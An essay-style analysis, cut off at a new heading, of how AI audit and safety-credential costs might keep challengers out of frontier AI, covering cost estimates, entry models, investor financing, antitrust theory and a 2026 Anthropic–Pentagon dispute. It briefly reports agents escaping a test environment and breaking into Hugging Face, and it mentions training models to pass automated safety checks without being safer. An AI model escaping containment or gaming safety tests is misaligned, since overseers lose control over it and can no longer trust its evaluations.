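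There are few estimates of what an audit costs. When the NTIA, a US federal agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, the US Chamber of Commerce said that audits cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another group said the cost was modest compared with that of developing a system. Both statements can be true for a frontier developer that spends billions on its systems.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025) estimates how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which still included regular outside audits. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, got the estimates by having leading language models read the bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. His *How much might AI legislation cost in the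 US?* (Rinehart 2025) lists hourly rates from $56.40 for an official mix of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers to $395 for contract engineers. At those rates, the first year would cost between about $60,000 and $1.1 million, plus the auditor's fee.

### The European estimates

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act, does not say how much compliance costs. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* found only a remark that the work "merits significant investment of time and resources". The research centre CSET considers the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Under the code, developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. The Commission has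 been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a more detailed estimate of compliance costs for models of different sizes, based on an earlier and stricter draft from the European Parliament. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the nonprofit assumed five additional staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, which comes to €362,500. External evaluation adds about €101,000, and documentation and quality management add €360,000. The total of about €824,000 is 1.34 percent of the investment in the model. For a model a hundred times larger, compliance costs about €1.4 million but is only 0.07 percent of the investment, because computing costs grow much faster.

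The Future Society was recommending stricter rules, and it made several assumptions that raise its cost estimate, including that a model fails its first external evaluation. However, it lowers compliance's share of the investment by counting the full price of the chips. This puts the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million and compliance at 0.22 percent of it. The same compliance work would be between 2 and 3 percent of the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4's final run. The Future Society counts the full price because it considers capital the bottleneck. That is reasonable for an entrant that buys its chips, but not for one that rents them, as MiniMax does.

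The calculation also assumes that every developer spends €41 million on staff for a year, whatever the size of its model. That is about two-thirds of the investment in the smallest model. If a developer replaced four-fifths of its staff with low-cost AI agents, the same compliance work would cost about 3 percent of its smaller budget.

### One investigation's bill

In 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. That is well above Wilson's budget for a complete set of tests, although investigating an incident differs from testing a model before release.

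The human effort was small by comparison. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. Even at the highest salary in The Future Society's calculation, about €425,000 a year, those 18 days of work would cost about €30,000. The auditor's computing may therefore come to cost more than its staff, and estimates based on staff hours would leave that cost out.

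Goyal and colleagues also tested how far an auditor can replace one resource with another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of a model's internal workings they could see. Extra queries and computing helped more than extra access when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer that had swapped in a false answer. A start-up that wants to protect its methods might therefore be able to offer an auditor more computing instead of more access, but only for some kinds of audit. Most of the models in the experiments were tiny, so the results can't be used to estimate what this trade would cost at the frontier.

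### How unreliable the estimates are

Official forecasts of compliance costs have a poor record. According to Rinehart, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018 and found that 76 were in hours, with no conversion to dollars. One estimate was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

Estimates of the burden of a single AI duty can differ widely, as they did for a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The rule would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. Officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. Trade associations said this was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Rinehart then asked three language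 models, which gave first-year estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He suspects that official projections are too optimistic, but the lowest of these estimates was below the official figure. The models had no invoices or time sheets, and Rinehart calls all of these estimates "heroic".

Estimates of the AI Act's cost differ even more. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 study that put compliance at up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, more than 200 times The Future Society's lowest share. The 2021 study came before the act had any rules for general-purpose models, and a modest business application has a much smaller budget than a frontier model to absorb the cost of paperwork. The 17 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to frontier models, though small models may face costs that high.

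American lawmakers have published little that would establish what a safety credential costs. The fiscal items in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 cover the state's own spending, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. Companies will not receive invoices for the audits Illinois requires until 2028. Until then, any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. If costs are ten times higher, the burden on a company with Anthropic's research budget would rise from 0.3 percent to about 3 percent, which it could still afford. For a specialist with a $10 million model, it would rise from 2.4 percent to 24 percent.

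### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

Small companies have the most to gain if AI agents can take over this compliance work. In the podcast interview *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier says that a typical start-up spends around $55,000 a month and may pay outside lawyers $5,000 just to update its privacy policy. A company like Google already has a large compliance team. Challengers at the frontier are much richer than Frazier's typical start-up, but they would also rather have their researchers work on models than on compliance.

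O'Keefe and Frazier disagree about how much to regulate AI, but both expect AI agents to do much of the compliance work cheaply. Agents could run safety tests, attack a model to find its weaknesses, watch for incidents, draft reports and correspond with regulators. They could not guard a data centre, replace people where a rule calls for human testers, or shorten a fixed waiting period. O'Keefe and Frazier's claim, which they call "fairly modest", is that costs will fall for the tasks AI can do and some rules will stay expensive.

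*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also suggests an "automatability trigger", under which a safety rule would take effect only once a cheap automated system could handle compliance. In the paper's example, the system must cost no more than $10,000 per model and have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each. A test at that price would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a $10 million model. The paper acknowledges the risk that a dangerous ability appears before the system that can test for it.

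*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks on frontier-level models had meanwhile risen 3- to 18-fold a year. The price per token was falling, but the cost rose because the newest models used many more tokens to reach their answers. A developer trying to match the leaders faces this rising cost, while one that stays behind the frontier should benefit from the falling price.

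Studies with human subjects are slow as well as expensive. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that a large uplift study can take months, and that repeating one for every release could stall a company's evaluations. It proposes using a model's benchmark scores to predict how much the model would help someone do harm, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. Because those predictions rely on experiments with older models, a company releasing its first model would need other developers to share their results.

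Cheap automated tests may also be easier to game. In the *Scaling Laws* interview, Alan Rozenshtein raised the concern that once companies know exactly what a machine will check, they can train a model to pass without making it safer. Frazier was less worried because he had in mind a tool that handles routine duties and brings no reward for a good result. A safety-linked benefit is a reward, so if passing a test gave developers access to government contracts, they would have a strong reason to train for the test. Whoever awarded the contracts would then need to pay for checks that are harder to anticipate.

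## Can a small cost still keep a challenger out?

A small added cost can keep a challenger out if the expected profit is also small. Suppose a challenger must spend $10 billion on computing and another $100 million, or one percent as much, on a credential. The credential would matter little to an investor who expected a $2 billion profit without it, but it would turn an expected profit of $50 million into a $50 million loss.

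### A simple model of entry

The following model uses a few symbols to make this precise. It is a simplification, not a published result, and at first it leaves out risk, delay and how rivals respond.

Suppose an entrant must spend K before it can sell anything. K includes the return its investors could have earned elsewhere, so any profit above zero makes entry worthwhile. The entrant expects revenue of R after the cost of serving its customers. Part of that revenue, B, depends on a safety-linked benefit, such as the right to sell to certain buyers. The credential required for the benefit costs c. In the earlier terms, c is the cost of admission and B is the cost of exclusion.

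If every company had the benefit for free, the entrant would earn:

*profit = R − K*

If only companies with the credential have the benefit, and the entrant is free to buy it, the entrant has two options:

*buy the credential: profit = R − K − c*

*go without: profit = R − K − B*

It will buy the credential if c is less than B and go without if c is more. So it loses whichever amount is smaller:

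*profit = R − K − min(c, B)*

If the gatekeeper refuses an entrant, the entrant cannot buy the benefit and loses B. In either case, entry is worthwhile only if the loss is smaller than R − K, the profit the entrant would make if the benefit were free.

K therefore matters only through its effect on that profit. An entrant that spends $1 billion and expects $1.2 billion can absorb a loss of up to $200 million. So can one that spends $10 billion and expects $10.2 billion, even though $200 million is 20 percent of the first company's spending and only 2 percent of the second's. McAfee and Mialon make the related point that most firms can pay capital costs of any size if entry is profitable.

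### Three cases with a $10 billion bill

| Case | Expected revenue (R) | Profit if the benefit were free | Loss | Profit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin, credential for sale | $12 billion | $2 billion | $100 million | $1.9 billion |
| Thin margin, credential for sale | $10.05 billion | $50 million | $100 million | −$50 million |
| Wide margin, credential refused | $12 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |

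An entrant with a wide margin pays for the credential and goes ahead, but the cost of the same credential stops an entrant with a thin margin. This assumes the benefit is worth at least $100 million. If it were worth only $20 million, the entrant with the thin margin would enter without the credential and still make $30 million.

In the last case, the credential costs the same but the entrant cannot get it, and a quarter of its expected revenue comes from customers who insist on it. Losing those customers turns its $2 billion profit into a $1 billion loss. Losing more than a sixth of its sales would be enough to keep the entrant out, because it needs $10 billion of its expected $12 billion in revenue to break even.

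How often a small cost stops entry depends on how many challengers expect only small profits. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected profits of the companies willing to enter are spread evenly between zero and $5 billion. A credential that costs $100 million would then deter 2 percent of them, and an exclusion that costs $3 billion would deter 60 percent.

Competition can push challengers towards the thin end of that range, since each new rival lowers prices for the next. Schmalensee shows this in a model in which one incumbent faces many potential entrants, each of which must sink the same cost to enter. Because a company either enters or stays out, the number of entrants stays the same over a range of costs and then changes suddenly. In his units, one company will enter if the cost is between 1/16 and 1/9, and a second will enter only if it is below 1/16, or 0.0625. If the cost is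 0.062, adding one percent takes it over that threshold, so the second company stays out and the market price rises by a third. If the cost is 0.10, adding one percent changes nothing. A small added cost therefore usually has no effect on competition, but it can have a large effect if it takes the total over a threshold.

### Why investors fund in stages

The model so far treats entry as a single decision by one company with enough money, but investors in a real challenger can stop at any funding round. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) explains why investors like having this option. It cites a study of a successful American venture capital firm whose partners had scored each start-up when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the start-ups' eventual performance was only 0.1. Investors who predict success this poorly have good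 reason to fund a small test first.

Their main example is a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, so it isn't worth funding all at once. Suppose an early experiment has a 10 percent chance of going well. A good result would raise the chance of success to 10 percent, and a bad one would lower it to zero. Investors would stop after a bad result, but after a good one they would spend $11 million for an expected $100 million, a gain of $89 million. A 10 percent chance of that gain makes the experiment worth up to $8.9 million.

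A safety-linked benefit can affect this calculation long before the company could use it. If lacking the benefit cuts a successful start-up's value from $1 billion to $750 million, the gain after a good result drops to $64 million and the experiment is worth only $6.4 million. Investors who would have paid $7 million for it will decline.

A credential also burdens early investors much less if it is required shortly before release rather than from the start. Suppose it costs $110,000, one percent of the main investment, and the experiment has a 10 percent chance of success. If the company pays only after the experiment succeeds, the expected cost is $11,000, compared with $110,000 if it must pay beforehand.

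Staged funding works best when the first test is cheap and informative. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that as some tests became cheaper, venture capital shifted towards ideas that investors could judge quickly. Complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and are less informative, made up a smaller share of innovation. A company trying to match the leading AI developers is probably working on a complex technology of this kind, because a small model may not show whether customers will pay for a large one.

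Investors also have to guess what other investors will do. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) describes how a sound company can fail because its current backers expect nobody to fund the next round. Suppose a challenger needs $1 billion now and $9 billion next year, after which it will be worth $12 billion. The second round would create a gain of $3 billion, so the first $1 billion is worth investing only if the chance of a second round is above one in three. If doubts about a credential lower that chance from 50 percent to 30 percent, the first investors' expected gain of $500 million becomes an expected loss of $100 million, even if their opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

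In the 2017 model, investors base these guesses on a public signal, such as a change in an industry's growth prospects. Losing a credential could have a similar effect on one company, although Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf were considering market-wide shocks. Investors can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but then they lose the option to stop funding it after a bad result. That option is worth most in the most innovative companies, so doubts about future funding hurt them most.

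### What a company can promise its investors

Even a project that everyone expects to be profitable may not be able to raise enough money. *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1997) explains that this is because investors cannot fully observe how hard the people in charge are trying. Founders might prefer a favourite research idea to a product that sells. To keep them working towards success, investors have to leave them a large enough share of the proceeds. The company can promise investors only what remains, its "pledgeable expected income", and must cover the rest of the project's cost with its own money.

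Suppose success would be worth $20 billion to the $10 billion entrant and has a 60 percent chance if the founders are diligent, which gives the same expected revenue of $12 billion as before. If they are not diligent, the chance falls to 40 percent, but they gain something worth $1 billion to them personally. To have reason to be diligent, the founders must receive at least $5 billion from a success, since a 20-point better chance of $5 billion is worth $1 billion. That leaves at most $15 billion for investors. They have a 60 percent chance of receiving it, so they will put in no more than $9 billion, and the company needs $1 billion of its own.

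With the $100 million credential added, the project still has an expected profit of $1.9 billion, but the company needs $1.1 billion of its own. If it has exactly $1 billion, it cannot go ahead. For a company short of money, the cost of a credential should therefore be compared with how much more the company could raise, which may be far less than its expected profit.

Investors' confidence has a larger effect than the credential's price. If they think the chance of success is five points lower, whether or not the founders are diligent, they will invest $8.25 billion instead of $9 billion. The $750 million difference is seven and a half times the credential's $100 million price. For a project twice the size in every respect, the same drop in confidence would reduce investment by $1.5 billion, while the credential's price would stay the same. The company would also need $2 billion of its own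 money instead of $1 billion, and planning a larger project doesn't give a start-up more money. A larger computing bill can therefore make the credential matter more, even as its price shrinks to a tiny share of that bill.

For this to happen, the credential would have to affect investors' confidence, and Holmstrom and Tirole suggest that is hard to do. In their model, a well-informed investor can monitor the founders and make it harder for them to neglect the project. Other investors then follow because the monitor has a large enough stake to do the job properly. A safety auditor who earns a fixed fee has no such stake and does not check whether the company will make money. The auditor's certificate is probably much less persuasive than an investment from a respected venture capital firm.

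### When a credential works as a signal

Investors might still learn something about a company from a safety credential, for instance that the company is well run. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a qualification can be informative in this way. In its model, employers cannot tell which applicants are productive, but they can see how much education each one has. They learn something from education only if productive people need less money, time or effort to get it. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and employers learn nothing.

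In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else. If the required level is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will reach it, because the extra pay of 1 is more than it costs them but less than it would cost the others. The requirement therefore separates the groups, although education in this example does not make anyone more productive.

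Suppose investors value a developer at $250 million more if it has a credential. A careful developer can obtain the credential for $100 million, while a careless one would have to spend $400 million rebuilding its security and retraining its models. Only the careful developer will apply, so investors can use the credential to tell the two apart. But if both can get it for $100 million, both will, and investors won't be able to distinguish them.

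It is hard to argue both that credentials are cheap and that they reassure investors, because investors learn little about a company from a credential that any company can easily obtain. They may learn more about a company that lacks it. If all but one of a dozen challengers hold an inexpensive credential, investors will wonder what is wrong with the last one, even if it lacks the credential only because the evaluator does not accept open-weight models.

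Spence also shows that signalling can leave people worse off. Without a signal, employers in his example would pay everyone the average. With it, the less productive workers get only 1, and the more productive workers can lose too if education costs them more than the raise it brings. Since any education level between 1 and 2 works as a signal, the market can settle on a higher requirement than necessary. Developers could likewise end up paying for expensive audits when investors would have learned just as much from cheaper ones.

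### Raising rivals' costs

Established companies may have reasons to want a high requirement. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways a dominant firm can weaken its competitors. It can price below cost, but it then loses money on every sale and must hope to recover it later. Or it can raise its competitors' costs, so that they sell less and it can immediately raise its price or market share. Salop and Scheffman mention a mandatory product standard as one method, because it may exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

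The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. The price will rise more if customers have few alternatives and keep buying. Suppose a new safety rule adds $20 per customer to smaller companies' costs and $4 to the incumbent's. If the market price rises by $10, the incumbent gains $6 per customer. A rule can therefore apply equally to every company and still favour the one that finds it easiest to follow. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement that hurt small firms more than dominant ones because the small firms relied more on labour.

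Most safety credentials don't fit this theory neatly. An audit or a set of tests is mainly a fixed cost, which stays the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that economists have traditionally studied variable costs, which rise with each sale. A rival already in the market has no reason to charge more because it paid for an audit last year. The incumbent gains only if the cost stops a rival from entering the market or makes one leave.

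A cheap credential is unlikely to keep out enough challengers to justify its cost to an incumbent. Suppose a new competitor would reduce the incumbent's profit by $1 billion, and a required credential would cost each company $100 million. The incumbent gains only if the requirement has more than a one in ten chance of keeping the competitor out. In the earlier illustration, where profits were spread evenly up to $5 billion, a $100 million credential deterred only 2 percent of challengers. Keeping competitors out would therefore be a poor reason to support the requirement. The incumbent would gain much more from deciding who qualifies.

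None of this shows that developers who support safety standards are trying to exclude anyone. A company can want a standard because it fears an accident, and the standard can still raise its rivals' costs. But the theory is a reason to check whether a rule's details, such as the number of staff it requires, match how its supporters already work.

### Denying an essential input

Exclusion costs a company most when it cannot operate without what it is refused. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, call an input essential if companies without access to it cannot cheaply duplicate it. In the model, B could then be as large as R, and no realistic profit margin would be enough.

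In the classic American case, a group of railways jointly owned a key crossing over the Mississippi at St Louis, along with its approaches and terminal, and excluded competitors outside the group. In 1912 the Supreme Court ruled that this violated antitrust law. Exclusion can also be partial. Several large airlines once owned the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. Smaller airlines could use the systems, but they paid a high price and their flights appeared where agents seldom looked on the screen. Rey and Tirole add that an extravagant price can amount to a refusal. A safety credential nominally for sale at $5 billion would have the same effect as a refusal to sell it.

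A coalition of AI companies has already drawn this kind of complaint. In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, exclusive access to the model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that this might count as an illegal joint refusal to deal. Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals could secure theirs, and the project included the security company CrowdStrike but left out many of its smaller competitors. Singh also feared that the group's shared practices would become industry standards that newcomers had to meet.

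These concerns are serious for companies that sell browsers or security software, but weaker for companies that develop frontier models. The members received a finished model for defensive work, which a developer does not need in order to train its own. OpenAI was not a member and has remained one of the leading developers. Chips would be a much better candidate for an essential input if access to them ever depended on a safety credential.

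An input or a group of customers can also matter without being essential, because a company with large fixed costs needs a minimum number of sales. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives the example of a market with 100 customers where a new company needs 15 to operate efficiently. If an incumbent signs 86 of them to exclusive contracts, only 14 are left, so the new company stays out.

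Rasmusen and colleagues found that an incumbent may be able to afford exclusive contracts when a newcomer needs a minimum scale. The older argument was that it could not, because customers would demand more in compensation than the incumbent could earn from being a monopoly. But customers who expect everyone else to sign also expect the newcomer to stay out, so they lose nothing by signing. In one of the paper's examples, a monopoly earns the incumbent $10 per customer and costs each customer $14. If the incumbent asks the 100 customers one at a time, it can pay the first 70 $14 each, or $980 in total. The other 30 then sign for nothing, because they can see that the incumbent will succeed without them. The incumbent earns $1,000 from the monopoly, $20 more than it paid.

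Customers who insist on a safety credential could reason like buyers who sign exclusive contracts, though they sign no such contract and nobody pays them. A bank may avoid a challenger without a credential because it expects other banks to do the same and doesn't want to depend on a supplier that might go out of business. If enough customers think like this, the challenger will fail even though each of them would have liked another supplier.

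### When admission is cheap and open

The best reply to all these arguments is that, in the model, an entrant free to buy a credential loses only the smaller of the credential's cost, c, and the benefit's value, B. If the credential costs $100 million, the entrant loses at most $100 million, whether the benefit is worth $200 million or $3 billion. Even a valuable benefit therefore excludes nobody if the credential is cheap and open to every entrant. To show that a safety-linked benefit keeps challengers out, a critic has to show that some of them cannot get the credential, or that its full cost is much higher than its price.

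A credential can also bring challengers in. The model's baseline is a world in which everyone has the benefit for free, but some benefits would not exist without a safety standard. Suppose some hospitals would buy frontier AI only if someone had tested it, and they account for $3 billion of the entrant's $12 billion in revenue. Without the credential, the entrant could expect only $9 billion, less than the $10 billion it must spend, so it would never start. With the credential, it makes a profit of $1.9 billion. An unknown company may gain more from such a test than Google or OpenAI, which customers already trust. This argument does not apply if the standard only moves existing sales from companies without the credential to companies with it.

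Antitrust authorities have long used open admission as a remedy. The Associated Press, a news cooperative, let its members block competing newspapers from joining, which led to a Supreme Court case in 1945. Rey and Tirole describe the remedy as allowing newcomers to join "at a reasonable price". Deciding what is reasonable is hard because authorities often lack the staff and expertise to work out what access costs. For collaborations like Project Glasswing, Singh proposes that companies ask the Justice Department to review their plans in advance. The department could then limit what the companies share and how long their exclusive access lasts.

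The cost of admission also depends on how long it takes. The voluntary government review agreed in August can take up to 30 days. According to Nolan, the government reportedly wants models that are nearly ready to launch, and the company's own employees would have limited access to them during the review. If the entrant's $10 billion earns nothing for the full 30 days, and its investors expect 15 percent a year, the wait costs about $120 million, which is more than the credential in the example. Unlike a fixed fee, this cost rises in proportion to what the company spends on computing.

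Uncertainty about getting the credential adds a further cost. Suppose the entrant with a wide margin has a one in five chance of being refused the credential, which would lose it $3 billion in sales. If it finds out only after spending its $10 billion, its expected profit falls from $1.9 billion to $1.32 billion. If it finds out beforehand, it can give up without spending the $10 billion, and its expected profit is $1.52 billion. An early answer is worth $200 million to the entrant, twice the price of the credential.

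## Do government contracts decide who can raise capital?

Direct sales to the government are too small to decide whether the leading developers get funded. Losing the government's approval can cost a developer much more than those sales, because companies that supply the government may also have to stop doing business with it. The best evidence on both points comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

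### What the Pentagon's awards are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office, the CDAO, announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The total depends on whether the office uses all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025). Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes, so it could bring in at most $100 million a year on average.

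That is a tiny share of Anthropic's sales. According to Particle News, the company's annualised revenue (its current pace extended over a year) rose from about $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion a few months later. The award could have supplied 0.7 percent of the first figure and 0.2 percent of the second. OpenAI's $200 million would pay for about a day and a half of the computing it has committed to in 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so its award is less than 0.1 percent of revenue. The share was probably larger for xAI, the youngest of the four.

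These figures understate how much the developers earn from government because they leave out models that agencies buy through cloud companies and other contractors. Even so, none of the four resembles a traditional defence company. Lockheed Martin gets 92.5 percent of its revenue from government contracts, according to Dubach, so its investors have to care about every decision the Pentagon makes.

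An award of this size would matter far more to a start-up. The $200 million over two years is a fifth of a $1 billion funding round, and $100 million a year would have covered 71 percent of MiniMax's research compute. But the CDAO chose companies it described as leading frontier developers. They had already raised the money to train advanced models, so the awards cannot explain how they first attracted investors.

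### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a top-secret clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and high-level security authorisations for government cloud services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

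On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Congress had written the supply-chain law to address sabotage by hostile powers. Anthropic refused, and pointed out that the first threat implied it was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

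The government then took four steps, which differed greatly in how much they barred.

| Step | What it barred | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive, 27 February | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies, after a phase-out of up to six months | A California court ruled on 27 August that agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Any commercial activity with Anthropic by companies that do business with the military | The California court ruled it unlawful |
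| Designation under a defence procurement law, 3 March | Anthropic's products and services in purchases for national security systems | The California court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, 3 March | Claude in the department's information systems, including use there by contractors | An appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September |

Hegseth's directive was by far the most threatening to Anthropic's business. Taken literally, it would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write advertisements. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department and did not affect the vast majority of them.

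### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations rested on different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended both directives and the first designation. On 27 August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company due process. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott a supplier. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose a different AI company.

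The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing military procurement during a war. They then upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered authorised.

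The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, but the wider bans remain unlawful under Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

Neither court found that Claude had failed a safety standard. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it insisted on restrictions it considered necessary for safety, so the case is evidence about the cost of being excluded, but almost none about the cost of qualifying.

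The dispute also shows the risk of relying on a government to hand out safety-linked benefits. Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, but the Pentagon had other priorities and continued to exclude Anthropic. Investors also could not have predicted such a quick decision by reading a safety standard. The Pentagon wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it.

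### How contractors spread the loss

Anthropic told Lin's court that, if the full ban stood, it expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the department, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. If that means at least $2 billion, the expected loss was at least 20 times what the July 2025 award could bring in each year, so most of the money at risk came from other sources.

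The estimate comes from a company trying to win a lawsuit, and the injunction kept anyone from finding out whether it was right. But the government offered no evidence against it, and there is a plausible mechanism behind it. A contractor that sells the Pentagon software containing Claude has to remove Claude. It could keep Claude in the version for private customers, but would then have to maintain two versions and show that they were separate. Using another company's model for everything may be cheaper. Trade associations told the court that their members were having to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts, and that they had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

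Booth reported that defence contractors were dropping Anthropic's technology within days of Hegseth's announcement. The reaction spread beyond defence. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns.

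On Amodei's reading of the formal letter, many of these customers had no legal reason to leave. Some were probably reacting to Hegseth's much broader directive, which was still in force, and others may have wanted to avoid a fight with the president. The law behind the first designation covers technology for sensitive systems, but not equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. A narrowly written exclusion should therefore cost a developer much less than this one could have, as long as customers believe it is narrow.

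For a safety-linked benefit, the rules for contractors could matter more than the size of the government's own purchases. OpenAI's proposed procurement rule would also cover products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. That would give contractors a reason to drop a challenger's unevaluated models, even if the challenger had never tried to sell to the government.

### What investors did

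Shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of about $380 billion, according to Booth. By mid-June it had raised another $65 billion, at a valuation that GovConWire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO* put at $965 billion. Its valuation grew to two and a half times its earlier level in about four months, while the Pentagon was calling the company a national security risk.

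A second conflict with the government followed in June, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Fortune (2026) asked whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion fully reflected the government's willingness to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. The department later lifted the restrictions.

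Anthropic disclosed both episodes when it prepared to go public. It warned of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the Pentagon's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). These warnings are weak evidence of actual losses, because companies have good legal reasons to mention everything that could go wrong. Anthropic's list of risks took up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages.

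Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, the most on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors bought the shares knowing that the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company two months earlier. A leading developer can evidently lose the Pentagon as a customer and still raise a record amount of capital.

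Anthropic's fundraising doesn't show that the wider ban would have been harmless, because that ban was in force for only 27 days before Lin suspended it. When the government argued that Anthropic's rising valuation showed it had not suffered, she answered that the rise reflected the injunction. Investors who bought shares in the spring knew that Lin had blocked the boycott by contractors, and those who bought in November knew that she had ruled it unlawful. They accepted the loss of the Pentagon's business and perhaps some risk of something worse.

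Anthropic's growth makes the effect of the dispute harder to measure. Quartz reported that the number of customers spending at least $1 million a year had more than doubled since February. The dispute may have attracted some users, since downloads of Claude rose 51 percent over the weekend when OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. But most of the revenue growth came from businesses, which probably had other reasons to buy. Anthropic might have grown faster or raised money on better terms without the dispute, but nobody can tell from a single company.

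### A company without Anthropic's customers

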